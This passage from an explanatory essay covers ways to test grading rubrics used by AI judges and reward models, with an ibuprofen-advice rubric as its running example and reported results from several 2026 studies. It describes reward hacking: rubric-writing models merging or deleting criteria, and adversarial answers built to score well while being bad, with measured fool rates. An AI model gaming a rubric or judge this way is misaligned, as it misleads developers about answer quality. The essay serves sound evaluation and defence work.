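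Suppose a model rates the relevance of C1 to C4 at 5, 4, 4 and 1 out of 5. The average, weighted by points, is 4.2. Someone then merges C1 and C4 into "names the risk and uses headings", worth 6 points. A reader who sees the kidney risk in the new criterion may well rate it 5, which would raise the average to 4.6. But answer A, which has no headings, now fails the merged criterion and scores 0.2. Answer B, which doesn't mention the danger, also fails it but scores 0.4, so B outscores A under the rubric with the better quality rating.

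Deleting every criterion except C1 could also produce a perfect mean content validity ratio, even though the remaining rubric can't distinguish an answer that suggests paracetamol from one that doesn't. Moving points from C1 to C4 leaves the mean ratio unchanged, because the panel votes on the criteria's wording and not their weights.

This becomes a practical problem when a developer uses such a measure as a target. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method, QSRG, that trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it partly on another model's assessment of their quality. If that assessment averages over criteria, the rubric writer could learn to merge and delete them. QSRG also rewards agreement with human preferences, which should limit this effect.

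### Scoring a varied set of answers

Tkachenko and colleagues' own method, Rubricon, tests criteria on sample answers while writing the rubric. For each task it takes five answers from a strong model and three from a weaker one, and has a judge check every criterion three times. A criterion's strong–weak edge is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$e(c)=\bar v_{\text{strong}}(c)-\bar v_{\text{weak}}(c).$$

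If four of the five strong answers and one of the three weak ones name the ibuprofen risk, C1 has an edge of 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. Rubricon writes five draft rubrics, keeps the one with the highest average edge, and fills gaps with criteria from the others. It later removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10.

With eight answers, that filter makes many mistakes. Suppose the strong model meets a useful criterion 70% of the time and the weak model 50%. Even with a perfect judge, the strong model's measured edge would fall below −0.10 about 18% of the time, and Rubricon would delete the criterion. The filter can also remove a sound criterion that penalizes padding if the strong model tends to ramble, as a filter for negative slopes can.

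Two further steps look for faults in the rubric that ordinary answers don't reveal. In the first, a model writes deliberately bad answers whose defects the rubric might miss, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists those defects. In the second, a model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion, and a reviewer lists what it still lacks. Rubricon turns relevant findings into new criteria. The second step mostly adds criteria for what to include, so on its own it would strengthen the incentive to write long answers.

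Rubricon also removes criteria that an evasive answer could meet. It might remove C2, because "ask your pharmacist" is typical of an evasive answer, even though the advice is sound.

Across the test sets with expert rubrics, Rubricon's rubrics matched the expert rubrics' rankings of answers 9% better than the best competing method's rubrics did. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on Rubricon's rubrics gave a HealthBench score 4.5% higher than training on rubrics from RRD, the method that splits and filters criteria. Both tests measure agreement with expert rubrics, so they would not reveal a weakness that expert rubrics also have.

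#### Attacking one criterion at a time

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, measured how easily answers can exploit the criteria in rubrics that apply to many tasks. Each criterion was scored from 0 to 10. For every criterion, one model wrote 500 answers meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge model scored them, and a third model, which didn't know the scores, decided whether each high-scoring answer was a real exploit. The fool rate is the share of answers that scored at least 7 and were real exploits.

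The researchers compared six ways of producing rubrics on their structure, reliability, fit with human preferences and resistance to attack. No method was best at everything. The table shows PReMISE's rubrics before and after a repair step, along with three of the other methods. Alpha measures agreement between judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Source of the rubric | Alpha | Fool rate | Agreement with human preferences |
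|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE | 0.53 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, repaired | 0.52 | 36.0% | 64.9% |

Judges agreed about equally well on the rubrics from Inverse CAI and AgentEval, but the Inverse CAI rubrics were much easier to exploit. Checking a rubric's reliability therefore doesn't replace trying to exploit it. A low fool rate doesn't always mean a rubric is good, either. On one dataset, Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to only 3% of the prompts, so the attacker had little to exploit.

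The repair used edits such as adding "do not reward headings that add no content" and capping the score of any answer with a false claim. It lowered the fool rate by about ten points with almost no loss of agreement, but it didn't make the rubrics better at predicting which answers people prefer. The fool rate is approximate. When three people checked 42 high-scoring answers, they agreed with 16 of the verifier's 22 exploit labels and found 3 exploits it had missed.

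Attacking each criterion separately would also miss the long list of interactions, because the list doesn't violate the purpose of either C1 or C3. To find it, an attacker has to aim for full marks on the whole rubric with a bad answer, as in *RubricArmor*.

### Testing against human preferences

Another check is whether a judge using the rubric prefers the same answers as people do. This check needs difficult pairs of answers, because on ordinary pairs judges can do about as well without a rubric. On Roy and colleagues' ordinary preference data, three judges asked only to name the better answer were right 68.2% of the time with no rubric and 68.3% with the best set of rubrics.

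*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 harder comparisons selected from existing collections. Each pair has complicated instructions, reasoning that had misled judges, or a worse answer that was much longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote a short rubric for each task without seeing the answers. The table gives the share of pairs in which a judge chose the answer that people preferred.

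| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven models tested judged more accurately with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves, by 22 to 28 points. Sampling more machine-written rubrics didn't help, but giving Gemini-3-Flash eight human criteria instead of two raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3%. The gap would probably be a different size on ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs that mislead judges. Newer models may also write better rubrics.

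In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate, but the machine-written one rewarded correct arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% scored higher than the one that asked. Each machine-written criterion would look reasonable to a reader who hadn't noticed that the rate was missing.

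Human-written rubrics had faults too. For one question about drinking water, both answers met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie using a criterion that was not in the rubric. Because the judge still picked a winner, an accuracy figure would not show the tie. Anyone using this kind of test should also record how often the rubric scores are equal.

### A trial training run

Preference tests use existing answers, while a short training run produces new ones that nobody wrote for the test. The faults a run can reveal depend on what the developer measures. In their dropout experiments, Yang, Guo and colleagues used both the training judge and a stronger judge to grade the policy every 20 steps on questions outside the training set. They tracked the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge credited. They also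 tracked the full rubric reward on the training questions, to check that a remedy wasn't just slowing the policy's learning.

A large gap between the two judges' scores at the start of training may only mean that one judge is more lenient, so a gap that widens during training is more informative. But both judges use the same rubric, so the trial also needs a rubric-free comparison like the one Mahmoud and colleagues made.

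### A procedure for the ibuprofen rubric

The following steps combine these tests, starting with the cheapest. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the revised weights below are illustrative.

1. **Rank some answers first.** Collect about ten answers, from dangerous to excellent, and ask a pharmacist to order them without seeing the rubric. Include one that names only the risk, one that is polished but omits it, and one that is badly padded. If the pharmacist sees the criteria first, the ranking may just repeat them.

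2. **Read the rubric.** Look for paraphrases, bundled requirements, points for appearance and errors that cost nothing. Here C1 bundles two risks, C4 rewards headings, and no criterion penalises false or irrelevant material. A revision could give 3 points for the kidney risk, 2 for the blood-pressure risk, 1 for saying who is most vulnerable, 2 for an alternative and 2 for advising a professional. It could subtract 5 for a false claim about a medicine and 4 if most of the answer is about other drugs or foods.

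3. **Score the answers by hand.** This shows what the rubric rewards when the grading is correct. The table lists six answers in an order that a pharmacist might give.

| Answer, best first | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| The risk, who is most vulnerable, paracetamol and a pharmacist | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Answer A | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Names only the risk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The long list, with two false claims | 1.0 | 0 |
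| Says the drugs are safe together and suggests a pharmacist | 0.2 | 0 |

4. **Attack the revision.** Ask a person or a model for the worst answer that can still score well. If the long list drops its false claims and adds a line on vulnerable patients, it scores 1.0 on the original rubric and 0.6 on the revision, just below answer A. With an irrelevance penalty of 3 points instead of 4, it would have tied with A. Keep the successful attacks as test answers, and check that each repair doesn't lower the scores of good ones.

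5. **Add the judge.** Have the judge model grade the same answers several times and compare its verdicts with the hand grading. The new penalties need the most attention, since the judge has to recognise a false claim about any medicine the answer mentions. Damaging good answers on purpose gives further cases with a known direction.

6. **Try the models that will use it.** For a leaderboard, score answers from several of the models and count ties. For training, sample eight attempts from the policy at each question and count ties among those. Keep safety criteria that every attempt meets, as penalties.

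7. **Check a random sample of the other rubrics.** A benchmark with thousands of rubrics is too large for this much care on each one. If 30 randomly chosen rubrics show no serious fault, as many as 10% of the rest could still have one.

8. **Run a short training trial.** Train a small policy on some of the questions, then have people compare its answers with the untrained model's on held-out questions, without the rubric or the models' names. If the rubric score rises while people increasingly prefer the old answers, stop and read the new ones. Add the worst of them to the test answers and return to step 2, with fresh questions for the next comparison.
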